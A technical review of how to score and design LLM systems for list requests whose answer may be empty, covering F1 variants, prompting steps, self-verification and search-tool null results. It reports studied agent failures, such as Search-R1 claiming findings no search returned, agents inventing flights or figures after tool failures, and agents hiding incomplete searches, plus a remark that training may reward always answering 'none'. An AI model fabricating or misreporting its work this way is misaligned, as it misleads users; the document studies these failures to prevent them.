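Micro-averaging, the other common method, pools the counts from all queries before calculating F1. Model A listed three of the six correct items and nothing else, so its pooled F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 6) = 0.67. Model B listed ten items, six of them correct, so its pooled F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.75, which now puts it ahead of A.

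The order changes because a correct empty list adds nothing to pooled F1. It has no matches, no listed items and no items in the answer set, so all three counts stay the same. Deleting the four empty queries from the test would leave A's pooled score at 0.67. Pooled F1 still penalises padding, because each false item increases the number listed.

There are at least two more ways to calculate F1 from the same replies:

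| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 per query | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| F1 from pooled counts | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| F1 from average precision and average recall | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Average F1 over non-empty replies only | 1.00 | 0.60 |

All four numbers could appear in a paper under the heading "F1", so a report should always state which method it used.

Averaging per query is the best of these for lists that may be empty, but its result depends on how many empty queries the test contains. If e is the share of empty queries, p the share of those that the model pads, and f its average F1 on the rest, then

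average F1 = e(1 − p) + (1 − e)f

For A this is e + 0.5(1 − e), and for B it is 1 − e. The two are equal when a third of the queries are empty. B scores higher when fewer are empty and A when more are, so the ranking can change even if the models don't.

Test makers choose this share, often for convenience. Only four of the 21 relations in the 2023 contest allowed an empty answer set. Kalo and colleagues noted that in many real domains most subjects have no items (very few people hold political office, for example) and suggested giving such subjects more weight in future. A developer who knows roughly how often real requests have no items can use that share in the formula in place of the test's.

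### Leaving out the empty replies

Model A gets a perfect score in the last row of the table because that measure excludes all seven of its empty replies, of which four were correct and three were wrong. By the same measure, a model could answer one easy query correctly, return nothing for the other nine, and score 1.00.

*QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in one supplementary table. The test asks about mergers, changes of chief executive and other company events reported in 22,984 news articles. One question asks which firms bought other firms in both 2012 and 2022. The main score is recall, which gives no credit for a false empty answer, but the table of precision and F1 covers only non-empty replies. The paper also gives each system's share of empty replies, so readers can add them back with a score of zero, assuming that every question had at least one correct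 item, as the paper's other figures imply.

| System | F1, non-empty replies only | Empty replies | F1 with empty replies as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the right articles | 66.5% | 17.1% | 55.1% |
| Model that searches repeatedly | 41.3% | 48.8% | 21.1% |
| Model that searches once | 38.6% | 32.7% | 26.0% |
| Database of events extracted from the articles | 31.3% | 11.8% | 27.6% |

The system that runs repeated searches falls from second place to fourth because it returned nothing for almost half of the questions, and the database moves up from fourth to second.

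Even the model that was given the right articles gave many false empty answers. It returned an empty list for 83 of the 91 questions about firms that meet two conditions. These replies are the test's clearest failure, but they are not included in the F1 table.

#### When an extra item may be correct

QO-Bench also shows a limit of counting extra items as errors. The researchers checked 1,376 of more than 16,000 candidate events, and the key contains 614 of those. One question asks for firms that were the target or buyer in both an announced and a completed deal in 2013. The database system included Trimble, which did announce and complete acquisitions that year according to the articles, but this entry is wrong by the key because the key omits Trimble.

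Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their precision figures as lower bounds and use recall as the main score. But padding a list doesn't lower recall, so a test for padding has to measure precision, which requires a complete answer key. A complete key is much easier to write for the requests in one email than for the events in thousands of articles.

### Complete lists with extra items

A model can also find every correct item and then add wrong ones. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 900 difficult web-search tasks, many of which ask for a list. Besides F1, it reports how many replies match the answer set exactly, how many contain nothing correct, and how many contain every correct item plus at least one wrong one. In one of its examples, a model asked which US states border Maine answers "New Hampshire and Vermont", although only New Hampshire does.

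Across ten systems, between 2% and 12% of replies were complete but had extra items. The lowest rate belonged to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which seldom found all the items in the first place. A better comparison divides by the number of replies that contained every correct item:

| System | Share of all replies | Share of replies with every correct item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.9% | 12.9% |
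| GPT-5 Pro | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| o3 Deep Research | 11.7% | 21.0% |

Haiku does no better than GPT-5 Pro by this measure. All these systems are old by late 2026, but the same correction would apply to newer ones.

The categories still miss some padding. A reply that leaves out one correct item and adds three false ones counts as "partially correct", and so does a reply that is merely short. Counting the extra items in each reply would distinguish the two.

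The scheme also doesn't handle questions whose correct answer is an empty set. Gupta and colleagues call a reply fully correct if it equals the answer set and fully incorrect if the two have nothing in common. When both are empty, both definitions apply. In practice, the grading model is instructed to return no verdict if the correct answer is empty. The paper describes distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist" as a skill that agents need, but rewarding the second reply would require changing the grader.

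### What to report

A single F1 score cannot show whether a model pads lists or withholds items. A report on lists that may be empty should give these figures as well, here for the ten queries above:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding rate: share of empty queries that got any entry | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False empty rate: share of other queries that got no entry | 50% | 0% | 100% |
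| Excess items: average number of wrong entries per query | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average F1 per query | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first two rows show how the models differ and which mistake each one makes. The report should also list excess items separately for the non-empty queries, where padding can be hard to notice among correct entries, and state the number of empty queries. With only four empty queries, one padded list changes the padding rate by 25 percentage points. With 100, an observed rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six points.

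The last column describes a hypothetical model that replies "none" to everything. Its score can be calculated from the answer key alone, and shows how much of a result a system could get without any knowledge of the answers. It is also useful to score the opposite extreme, a system that never replies "none". According to *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, the AKBC organisers' baseline never returned an empty list, so it scored zero on every empty query. Such queries made up 18% to 42% of the training data, depending on the relation.

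In the 2025 contest, always answering "none" would have beaten every entrant on the city-of-death questions. Kalo and colleagues do not give the number of empty answer sets, but it can be inferred from their averages. Recall is always 1 on an empty set, so no system's recall can be lower than the share of empty sets. The lowest recall was 0.58, so at most 58 of the 100 sets were empty. The baseline had a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.08. If it named one city per person, at most eight were right, so at least 57 sets were empty. Always answering "none" would therefore have scored 0.57 or 0.58, while the best entrant scored 0.56.

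That entrant's system did well on land neighbours, scoring 0.89 on a relation where at most 15% of the answer sets were empty. The always-"none" score needs to be reported next to each relation's result, because one average over all six would hide the difference between relations.

The results in *TyDI QA-WANA* raise the same doubt. In Algerian Arabic, 69.6% of the questions have no answer in the article, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48.2% and 48.9%. Always replying "no answer" would probably have scored higher than both models there and in Iraqi Arabic, Armenian and Tajik. The comparison is approximate because the shares of unanswerable questions cover the whole dataset, while the scores cover only the development set, which has just 86 questions in Tajik.

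Developers who use such a score as a training reward have even more reason to first calculate what a system that always answers "none" would score, since a model in training may settle on that reply. If that system scores close to the best one, the test needs more queries whose correct answer includes items, or separate scores for queries whose correct answer is empty.

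## Prompts and checks that let a model answer none

The AKBC contest entry in *REAP* makes the model decide whether an answer can exist before it tries to recall one. This is the second of five steps that a prompt can set out for almost any list request:

1. Define the condition, including what does not count.
2. Decide whether any item can exist.
3. Collect candidates.
4. Check each candidate separately.
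5. Write the list in the required format.

A model that starts by writing the list has to decide whether to include anything at the same time as it decides what to include. The five steps separate these decisions. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but there is evidence on most of the steps.

### Deciding whether an answer can exist

REAP runs on Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model that has to answer from memory. When asked where a person died, the model first records whether the person is alive. It then identifies which person of that name is meant, recalls the city or town of death, and reduces this to a place name. Finally, it writes the answer, which is an empty list if it recorded "ALIVE TODAY".

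When asked where a company's shares trade, the model identifies the company and then checks whether it is private, a non-profit, or a subsidiary without its own listing. If any of these is true, the answer is an empty list, as it should be for Mars, the private confectionery company. For other companies, the model then recalls the exchanges by their full names.

The check replaces a question that presumes an answer exists ("Which exchange?") with a question about whether there is one ("Is it listed at all?"). Jung and Gonen's results on invented terms suggest why this might help. Their models' answers expressed doubt about a term far more often when the question was whether it existed than when the question was what it meant.

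REAP's developers measured the check's effect by removing it and rerunning the system on 475 validation queries. Average F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.57. Nearly all of that loss came from two relations with 100 queries each, city of death (0.50 to 0.36) and stock exchanges (0.76 to 0.57).

These are net figures. The check probably removed some correct cities along with the false ones, and the paper does not count the two separately. REAP's 0.50 on city of death is only a little better than what a system that always answers "none" would get. That system would probably score no more than about 0.42, because at most 42% of the training queries for any relation have an empty answer.

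#### Missing evidence is a different result

REAP also returns an empty list when the model has no information about where someone died. The contest rewards this, but a user who reads "none" could conclude that a long-dead person is still alive. The model's notes record whether the answer is "none" or "cannot tell", but the system drops this distinction when it writes the final list. A developer could keep it by adding a status field with a separate value for each.

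Even a model's memory that someone is alive is weak grounds for answering "none". Albert-Roulhac (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*, describes ReWiSe, the system that won the 2025 contest, and points out that death is permanent but old reports of someone being alive can go out of date. In one of ReWiSe's worked examples, the answer is "None" on the grounds that no available information suggests the photographer Konrad Rufus Müller has died. An assistant that copied this reasoning would present a gap in its knowledge as a fact about him.

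#### Why "none" should not compete with the items

ReWiSe asks the model each question 20 times and combines the answers. For a person's city of death, it takes the most common answer, which can be "None". Asked where Nicolae Martinescu died, the model gave the correct answer, Bucharest, six times, "None" five times, Paris four times, and five other places once each.

15 of the 20 answers agreed that he had died, so the vote should not have been this close. If two of the votes for Bucharest had gone to new places instead, "None" would have won with a quarter of the votes. A developer could avoid this by first counting how many answers name any city, and choosing among the cities only if most do.

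#### When only reading can settle it

A model can rule out a stock exchange for Mars just by knowing that the company is privately owned, but it has to read an email to rule out requests in it. With documents, the second step can establish only whether the source is present, complete and of the right kind. If it is, the model still has to look for candidates, and it can answer "none" only after finding that none qualifies.

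### Examples with empty answers

Some entrants in the first LM-KBC contest, in 2022, tried to make empty answers possible. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes ProP, which used GPT-3 and won one of the contest's two tracks. Each prompt began with four worked examples, at least one of which had an empty answer if the relation allowed it. The prompt about places of death, for instance, gave empty lists for Barack Obama and Elon Musk and cities for two people who had died.

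The researchers report no comparison with prompts that lacked the empty examples, so it is unclear how much these helped. They did compare two ways of writing an empty answer, an empty list and a list containing the word "None":

| Relation | F1 with an empty list | F1 with "None" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | 0.590 | 0.770 |
| Instrument a person plays | 0.502 | 0.568 |
| Cause of death | 0.553 | 0.593 |
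| Neighbouring countries | 0.766 | 0.749 |
| Place of death | 0.820 | 0.780 |

The better wording differed by relation, but most differences were small. Each relation had 50 test subjects, so the gap on place of death amounted to about two people. Only the gap on parent companies was large. About two thirds of the companies in that set have no parent, so always answering "none" would have scored about 0.68, better than the prompt with empty lists but worse than the one with "None".

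Alivanistos and colleagues suggest that the word "None" encourages the model to leave out answers it is unsure of. If so, part of the improvement comes from abstention, and the word will sometimes lead the model to answer "None" when correct answers exist. Developers should try both wordings on their own data and count both incorrect items and false "None" answers.

The examples in a prompt also have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. One example in ProP's border prompt gave Venezuela as a neighbour of Dominica, an island whose only border with Venezuela is at sea. Another gave no neighbours for Fiji, which also has sea borders, so it was unclear whether sea borders counted. Asked about Barbados, GPT-3 answered "Trinidad and Tobago", but the answer key had an empty list. REAP's prompt explicitly excludes sea borders, has the model look for neighbours in each of the four compass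 directions, and gives "NONE" as the answer for island countries.

### Checking candidates one at a time

After GPT-3 produced a list, ProP turned each entry into a statement such as "Niger neighbours Libya", had the model label it true or false, and removed the entries labelled false. Only 60.8% of these removals were right. The rest deleted answers that were in the answer key.

The researchers applied the check only to the five relations where it had helped on the development set. On that set, precision rose from 0.736 to 0.741 and recall fell from 0.699 to 0.692, which left F1 almost unchanged. On the test set, F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.676.

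Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had more success with a different kind of check. The model drafts a list, writes questions to test the entries, answers them, and revises the list. In their example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model writes a question about where she was born, answers Chicago, and removes her.

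The method was tested on Llama 65B with 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city. The average number of wrong entries per list fell by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right ones fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. Precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

The revised lists averaged about one entry, although a typical question had around 600 correct answers. Any empty list was a false empty answer, and the paper does not report how many there were. On a harder set of 55 questions, a version that answered each checking question in a separate prompt removed fewer correct entries. The average number of wrong entries per list fell from 4.05 to 1.52, while the average number of correct entries fell only from 0.55 to 0.52.

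The method works because the model knew more than its lists suggested. Only about 17% of the entries in its draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Two details of the checks made a difference on the harder set:

- **Hiding the draft.** Precision was 0.22 when the model answered each question without seeing its draft, and 0.15 when everything was in one prompt. With the draft in view, a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.
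- **Asking open questions.** Precision was 0.22 with open questions such as "Where was she born?", 0.19 with yes-or-no questions that the model wrote, and 0.16 with the fixed question "Does X answer the question?" Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposes.

ProP's true-or-false statements have the same weakness as yes-or-no questions, which may be one reason the statements achieved so little. Both systems are obsolete as of late 2026, but the two details are easy to copy.

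### How well newer models check their own lists

Results from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on how good the first list was. *Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 100 queries from the 2025 contest. The model scored each of its own candidates from 0 to 100 three times, and the system kept those that averaged at least 50. F1 rose from 0.152 to 0.360 and precision from 0.101 to 0.438, while recall hardly changed, from 0.310 to 0.305.

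The contest's rule for empty lists, if the researchers used it, inflates both average precision and average recall, so the steady recall is less reassuring than it looks. F1 is the safer measure here, and the filter clearly improved the F1 of a weak first list.

A better first list leaves less for a check to do. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a set of documents and 100 questions with lists as answers:

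| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Evidence and a verdict for each candidate | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| The same, then a separate check of each candidate | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| No first list, only a check of each document found | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from having the model write down evidence for and against each candidate before giving a verdict. This takes one prompt, whereas checking candidates separately takes one prompt per candidate and added only 0.02. With 100 questions, a difference that small could be chance.

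The check also reconsidered candidates that the model had first rejected, so it could raise recall, which a check that only deletes entries cannot do. In another version, where the model reasoned in prose first, the check raised precision from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.71.

#### Whole lists and single entries

Asking a model to review its whole list takes less compute than checking entries separately, but is probably less effective. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, report that a model grading a full list tends to accept it if most entries look plausible, so their scoring program has the grader judge one entry at a time. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that models often overlook errors when asked to find them, but can identify an error when told where it is. Checking a single entry directs the model to where an error could be.

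Such a check could also catch grounded padding such as "Thanks, Alan", because a model should find nothing when asked what Alan wants the reader to do in that line. None of these studies measured this.

#### Strict checks can delete true items

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tests self-checks on single answers instead of lists. The checking model accepted at most 5.2% of incorrect answers on three sets of maths and science problems, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 86.7% on the easiest set to 60.8% and then 25.0% on the hardest. A list filter that behaved like this would remove nearly all the padding but also, on difficult requests, most of the true items.

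*UQ* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on 500 candidate answers, few of which were right. The simplest check accepted 92% of the right answers, but only 15% of the answers it accepted were right. The strictest check raised that share to 40% but accepted only a quarter of the right answers. Models also overrated their own answers and those of closely related models, which is a reason to check answers with an unrelated model.

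On newer models, asking separate questions, as in Chain-of-Verification, works only modestly better than a plain review. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), it raised the share of wrong responses that models flagged from 55% to 59% across eight models, with no increase in false alarms. Larger models were not consistently better at it.

A check that rejects every candidate doesn't prove that no correct answers exist. If a model generates five names but can't confirm any of them, it should report that instead of answering "none".

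### Writing the list last

REAP has the model recall and reason in ordinary text, then converts the result to JSON. A simple program handles the conversion for about 80% of queries, and the model handles the rest.

The conversion itself can add entries. In the tests by Clay and colleagues, a program searched each reply for names and numbers, and if it found none, the model tried to extract an answer. Removing this fallback raised F1 from 0.152 to 0.283, more than half of the gain from the scoring filter. Because the fallback ran exactly when a reply seemed to contain no answer, it probably turned some correct empty answers into wrong ones. A conversion step should pass on an empty result unchanged.

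Whether a model should reason in prose before it writes JSON depends on the model. Scales and colleagues used a JSON layout with fields for evidence and reasoning ahead of the verdict. Adding prose reasoning before the JSON raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.76 for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.76 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are old, so developers should test this on the models they use. With or without the prose, the evidence should come before the verdict, and the final list last.

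A format check can also bring back a minimum count by accident. ListQA's check requires at least three entries, which is reasonable there because every reference answer has between three and ten. If it were reused on real requests, it would mark correct lists with fewer than three entries as malformed.

### A sample prompt

This example prompt applies the five steps to the requests in an email. It is based on the findings above, but nobody has tested this exact wording.

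> List every request in the email below. A request is something the sender wants the reader to do or answer. Greetings, thanks and background information do not count. First, check that the email is present and complete. If it is not, use the status "cannot tell" and state what is missing. Next, copy out each sentence that might contain a request. There may be none. For each sentence, write what the sender wants the reader to do or answer. If you cannot name anything, reject the sentence. Judge each sentence on its own, however many you have already accepted or rejected. Finally, write JSON with two fields. "status" is "found", "none" or "cannot tell". "items" holds the accepted sentences and may be empty. For example, the email "The slides are attached. Thanks for yesterday." gives {"status": "none", "items": []}, and "Could you send me the invoice? Thanks, Ann." gives {"status": "found",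 "items": ["Could you send me the invoice?"]}.

The third instruction uses an open question because models too readily answer yes to "Is this a request?" If mistakes matter a lot, a program can send each candidate to a second model with the email but without the other candidates. When the model has to answer from memory, the first instruction should instead have it state a fact that could rule out any answer, such as whether the company is private.

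| Step | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the condition | Entries of a similar but wrong kind, such as sea borders | Someone has to write a definition for each kind of list |
| Decide whether any item can exist | Invented answers about living people or private companies | False empty answers when the model misjudges or merely lacks information |
| Collect candidates | Missed items | Longer output, with more wrong entries to reject |
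| Check each candidate | Invented entries, and possibly grounded padding | Some true items, and an extra model call for each candidate if the checks are separate |
| Write the list last | Entries that exist only to fill the format | Longer output, and a conversion step that can add errors |

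## Reporting a search that found nothing

A model that has to search for items can correctly give an empty answer only if it can detect that the search found nothing suitable. Most search tools make this difficult.

Many assistants use vector search, which turns the query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Some document is always closest, even if it has little to do with the query. According to Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, such a search returns as many results as the developer asked for, or 50 by default, even for a nonsensical query. It returns fewer only if the index holds fewer documents. A keyword search can return nothing if the index lacks the term. Developers can set a minimum similarity score for vector search, but Microsoft lists this as a preview feature and warns that minimum scores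 work poorly for searches that combine vectors with keywords.

An assistant searching for emails about a boiler repair may receive five emails about other repairs, with no indication that they don't match.

### What happens when the tool can report a miss

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested having the search tool return a short message instead of passages when the index doesn't contain the answer. They ran each of 557 questions twice, once with the full index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once with a filter that removed the articles supporting the answer and any other passage that contained it. They therefore knew that the index lacked the answer in the filtered runs, and that any correct answer in those runs had to come from the model's memory.

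Seven agents, which are models that can call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next, were tested on the questions. Each agent could search up to eight times per question, and the prompt for all but one allowed "unknown" as a final answer.

The message had a large effect on the Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The table shows how often they abstained, on average, when the index did not contain the answer.

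| What the search tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The same passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% |
| The code, with an explanation that the search found nothing reliable and the index might lack the information | 83.7% |
| The code and explanation, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

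With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning had little effect, probably because the agents could still see the passages. When the tool returned passages as usual, 65% of wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage.

The added advice mattered most for Haiku, which abstained 57% of the time with the explanation alone and 81% with the advice. Putting a similar instruction in the system prompt while the tool still returned irrelevant passages raised the three agents' average abstention rate to only 32.3%. For agents like these, developers should change the tool before working on the prompt.

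### Agents that answer anyway

The message barely affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, two much stronger models. They abstained 1.4% of the time with the usual passages and 3.2% with the explained message. After the message they answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%. The 43% figure may be too high, because the scoring program looked for exact strings and could miss a correct answer worded differently.

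A correct answer from memory can be useful if the assistant makes clear that the search did not find it. But these questions were about public facts. A model's memory doesn't include the contents of a user's inbox, so the result may not apply to private records.

The system-prompt instruction had more effect on these two models, raising their average abstention rate to 17.3%. In Opus, however, it mostly suppressed correct answers. Averaged over the two sets of questions, correct answers fell from 41% to 26%, while wrong ones fell only from 51% to 47%. Opus withheld more answers but does not seem to have become much better at choosing which ones to withhold.

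Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never abstained. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the answer key, so "unknown" never earned a reward. In 72% of its wrong replies after a refusal, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius," which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from its searches.

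### What false refusals cost

In these experiments the tool reported a miss exactly when there was one, because the researchers had created the gaps themselves. A real tool has to guess when to report a miss, and Chandradevan and colleagues also tested how well a tool could do this.

Their simplest detector looked for patterns in the search scores. They tuned it to mistakenly refuse no more than 5% of answerable questions. With Qwen3-8B, it caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in the first set and 37% in the second. The model's abstention rate rose from 15% to 26% in the first set and from 12% to 26% in the second.

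A stricter detector used a language model to reject irrelevant passages, and reported a miss if none remained. On two sets of questions, it caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable ones, and Qwen3-8B abstained on 54% and 57% of them. But it also reported a miss for at least one search on more than a quarter of the answerable questions. For Haiku, on one set, that share was 52%, and correct answers to answerable questions fell from 54% to 45%.

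In a list request, each false refusal can remove correct items or leave the answer wrongly empty. One untested way to limit the damage would be to show the rejected passages to the user but not to the model, because the model tends to answer from whatever passages it is given.

### When zero rows is the mistake

A database lookup sometimes returns an empty list only because the search was wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SilentProbe* from a commercial people-search service. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417. The same search with "vice_president" found none, because the service recognises only "vp". The service returned zero rows and a success code, exactly as it would if no such people existed.

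A wrongly formatted search can also return too many results. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people. A model that relied on this result would add people from companies of the wrong size to its list.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models everyday tasks that required live searches. For one field, a person's department, the service's description gave "executive" as an example but did not list the other accepted values. None of the 88 attempts used an accepted value. The models tried sensible words such as "engineering", which the service doesn't use.

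The researchers then let each model continue for up to four turns and had another model classify its final reply. In 94 conversations, the model ended with an empty result:

- 12% of the models' attempts included a second search with a different value, and none of these recovered any real results.
- 41% of the final replies told the user that no such people existed, including 28% that did so without any hedge.
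- 12% gave an invented figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies".
- More than half contained some kind of hedge.

The categories overlap, because a reply can hedge and still give a false "none". Hedging is better than plain denial, but it leaves the user to figure out what went wrong, usually without seeing the search value that caused the problem.

These rates apply to a field that the researchers chose because its accepted values were hard to guess. Two other services produced no false empty results in 384 attempts. On one of them, the accepted values were standard language codes, which the models had already learned. The researchers disclose a link to the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

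The best remedy is to list the accepted values in the tool's schema. Doing this cut failures on the department field from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. The list guides the model's choice and lets software reject a wrong value with a useful error. In a separate test across 27 vendors, wrong values produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema stated the rule. When only the written description stated it, 44 of 61 cases failed silently.

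For services that a developer can't change, Li and colleagues suggest repeating the search without the filter. If this returns rows, the filter caused the empty result, but that result may still be correct, because the same thing would happen if no records matched the filter. The agent should therefore check which values appear in the returned records, then test the filter with one of those values.

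### Telling a failed search from an empty one

Models report failures much better when the tool signals them. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that contained no usable answer. The model never misreported a result that carried an error status. When the status was "ok", the model gave a false value or a false excuse in 45.3% of cases where the tool had blanked out the value, and in 8.1% of cases where the result was empty.

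Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering reduced misreporting from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. But every result in the test was unusable, so it can't show whether the extra line would also make the model reject good ones.

The instruction also told the model to treat an empty result as a failure. That makes sense when a user asks for a bank balance, but an empty result may be the correct answer to a list request. A search tool for lists should return different statuses for "no matches", "search value not recognised" and "search did not run".

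*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a flight-search agent that never ran a search that should have returned 74 flights. When the user asked for flights under 30,000 points, the agent invented two, and when the user raised the limit, it invented three more. Another version of the agent showed an empty table in the same situation. This was also wrong, but the user could see that something was missing and try again.

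### Searches that stop too early

An agent can also miss items because it reads only part of a collection. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every matching document in ten large collections, such as every medical paper that reported a certain drug reaction. About 4% to 8% of the documents matched. Each agent completed 100 runs, and the researchers checked whether it acknowledged in its final message that the search might be incomplete.

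| Agent | Average recall | Runs that admitted possible gaps | Runs that mentioned only a limit of the method | Runs that mentioned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 72 | 27 | 1 |

The agent that found the most also reported most often that it might have missed something, so a user who judged completeness by how confident the final message sounded would trust the wrong agents.

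The two GPT models mostly wrote programs that searched for patterns in the text. In one run on 290,956 short documents, GPT-6.1-Sol saw no text from 98.9% of them and found only 18% of the matches. The main difficulty was searching. When the researchers gave the agents just 100 documents per task, all three averaged an F1 of about 93% or 94%.

Every collection contained many matches, so the test doesn't directly measure how often an agent wrongly answers "none". But if a collection held just one match, an agent with 63% recall would probably miss it in more than a third of runs. Unless the agent reported that its search was incomplete, a user couldn't tell its "none" from a well-founded one.

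Zhang and colleagues had a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document. This cost about $29 in total for the ten tasks, compared with $317 for Opus. But GPT-6-Luna missed about a fifth of the matches (its recall was 80.8%), so even a complete reading doesn't prove that a set is empty.

The most useful admission was that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". Readers can use these numbers to judge how much weight a null result deserves, which they can't do with a general remark that "some items may be missing".

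#### When "I could not find it" is accurate

In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) examined how a web-search agent failed on BrowseComp+, a test whose questions identify a person, place or work through several obscure clues. Every question has an answer. The agent, which used the small model gpt-5-mini, failed on 63 of 100 questions. In 30 of these cases it named the wrong person or thing and cited a source. In the other 33 it gave no answer, for example reporting that it "could not find a single person who satisfies all parts of your query".

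The test scored all 63 replies as wrong, although in 33 of them the agent gave no answer and honestly reported that it had found nothing. Those 33 would have been false only if the agent had also claimed that no such person existed.

The failures also reflect the search more than the model's ability to read. The same model answered 79% of the questions correctly when it used a search system that Chen and colleagues had designed and a collection that contained the necessary documents.

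### What a lookup must return before an agent can give a number

A search may return one matching item and omit another. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. They varied what the search returned and measured how often agents acted on one record without first asking the user. The table covers 16 tasks of this kind.

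| What the search returned | What it shows about the number | Older agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | At least one exists | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, and a note that there may be others | At least one exists | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match, and a total of two | Exactly two exist | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | Exactly two exist | 20% | 0% |

The older group had up to 36 agents, and the newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An agent that received only the first match could not have known about the other reservation unless some other detail revealed it. Better models don't solve this problem, because the necessary information never reaches them.

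The note made the newest models cautious, but they also stopped in most cases where only one reservation existed. Giving the total number of reservations avoids this, because the agent can act when there is one and ask when there are two.

The same rule applies to list requests. An assistant can say "you have two reservations" only if the tool returned a complete list or a total. Otherwise it should say "I found two". A total doesn't identify the items, so an assistant that receives one record and a total of two has to fetch the other record before it can list both.

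Many real tools don't indicate whether a list of results is complete. Zhao and colleagues had a language model review the code of 418 lookup tools. Some of the tools in public toolkits and servers limit the number of results, and about two in five of these gave no sign when more records existed. Nearly all of these limits were ten or higher, so an agent should suspect that a list with exactly ten entries is incomplete.

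A limit on the number of results matters less when a search returns nothing. If a tool applies the right filter and returns zero rows, the limit hasn't cut off any matches. But if an agent fetches the latest ten emails and then looks through them for messages from the landlord, finding none doesn't rule out older ones.

### A template for a null result

The evidence above suggests that a null result should include five pieces of information:

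| What to report | What it helps the reader notice |
|---|---|
| The source searched | The assistant looked in the wrong place |
| The search terms and filters | A term was misspelled, too narrow or unknown to the tool |
| The date up to which the source is complete | Recent items are missing |
| What the search left out, with numbers if possible | The agent read only part of the source, or the tool cut off the results |
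| The nearest misses, and why they don't qualify | The assistant understood the request too narrowly |

Software should fill in as much of the description of the search as possible from the search log, because a model describing its own searches may invent findings, as Search-R1 did. For the same reason, the nearest misses should come from real search results. The reply should keep them separate from the answer so they don't pad it, and one or two are usually enough.

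Nobody has tested this template, and a long report after every failed search would be tiresome. For a simple request, a sentence naming the source and the main gap may be enough.

#### A worked example

Suppose a user asks on 5 December, "Which invoices from Harlow Plumbing haven't we paid?" The assistant searches the company's accounts system for the supplier's name and the status "unpaid", and gets zero rows.

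1. It repeats the search without the status and gets 14 invoices, with a total of 14. The supplier's name therefore works, and the list is complete.
2. It reads the status of each invoice. All 14 are marked "settled", so "unpaid" may not be a value that the system uses.
3. It looks at other suppliers' invoices and finds that the system marks unpaid ones as "open". A search for "open" invoices across all suppliers returns 23, which confirms that the filter works.
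4. It searches for "open" invoices from Harlow Plumbing and gets zero rows.
5. It checks when staff last added invoices and finds that the records run to 3 December. It has no access to the shared inbox where new invoices arrive.
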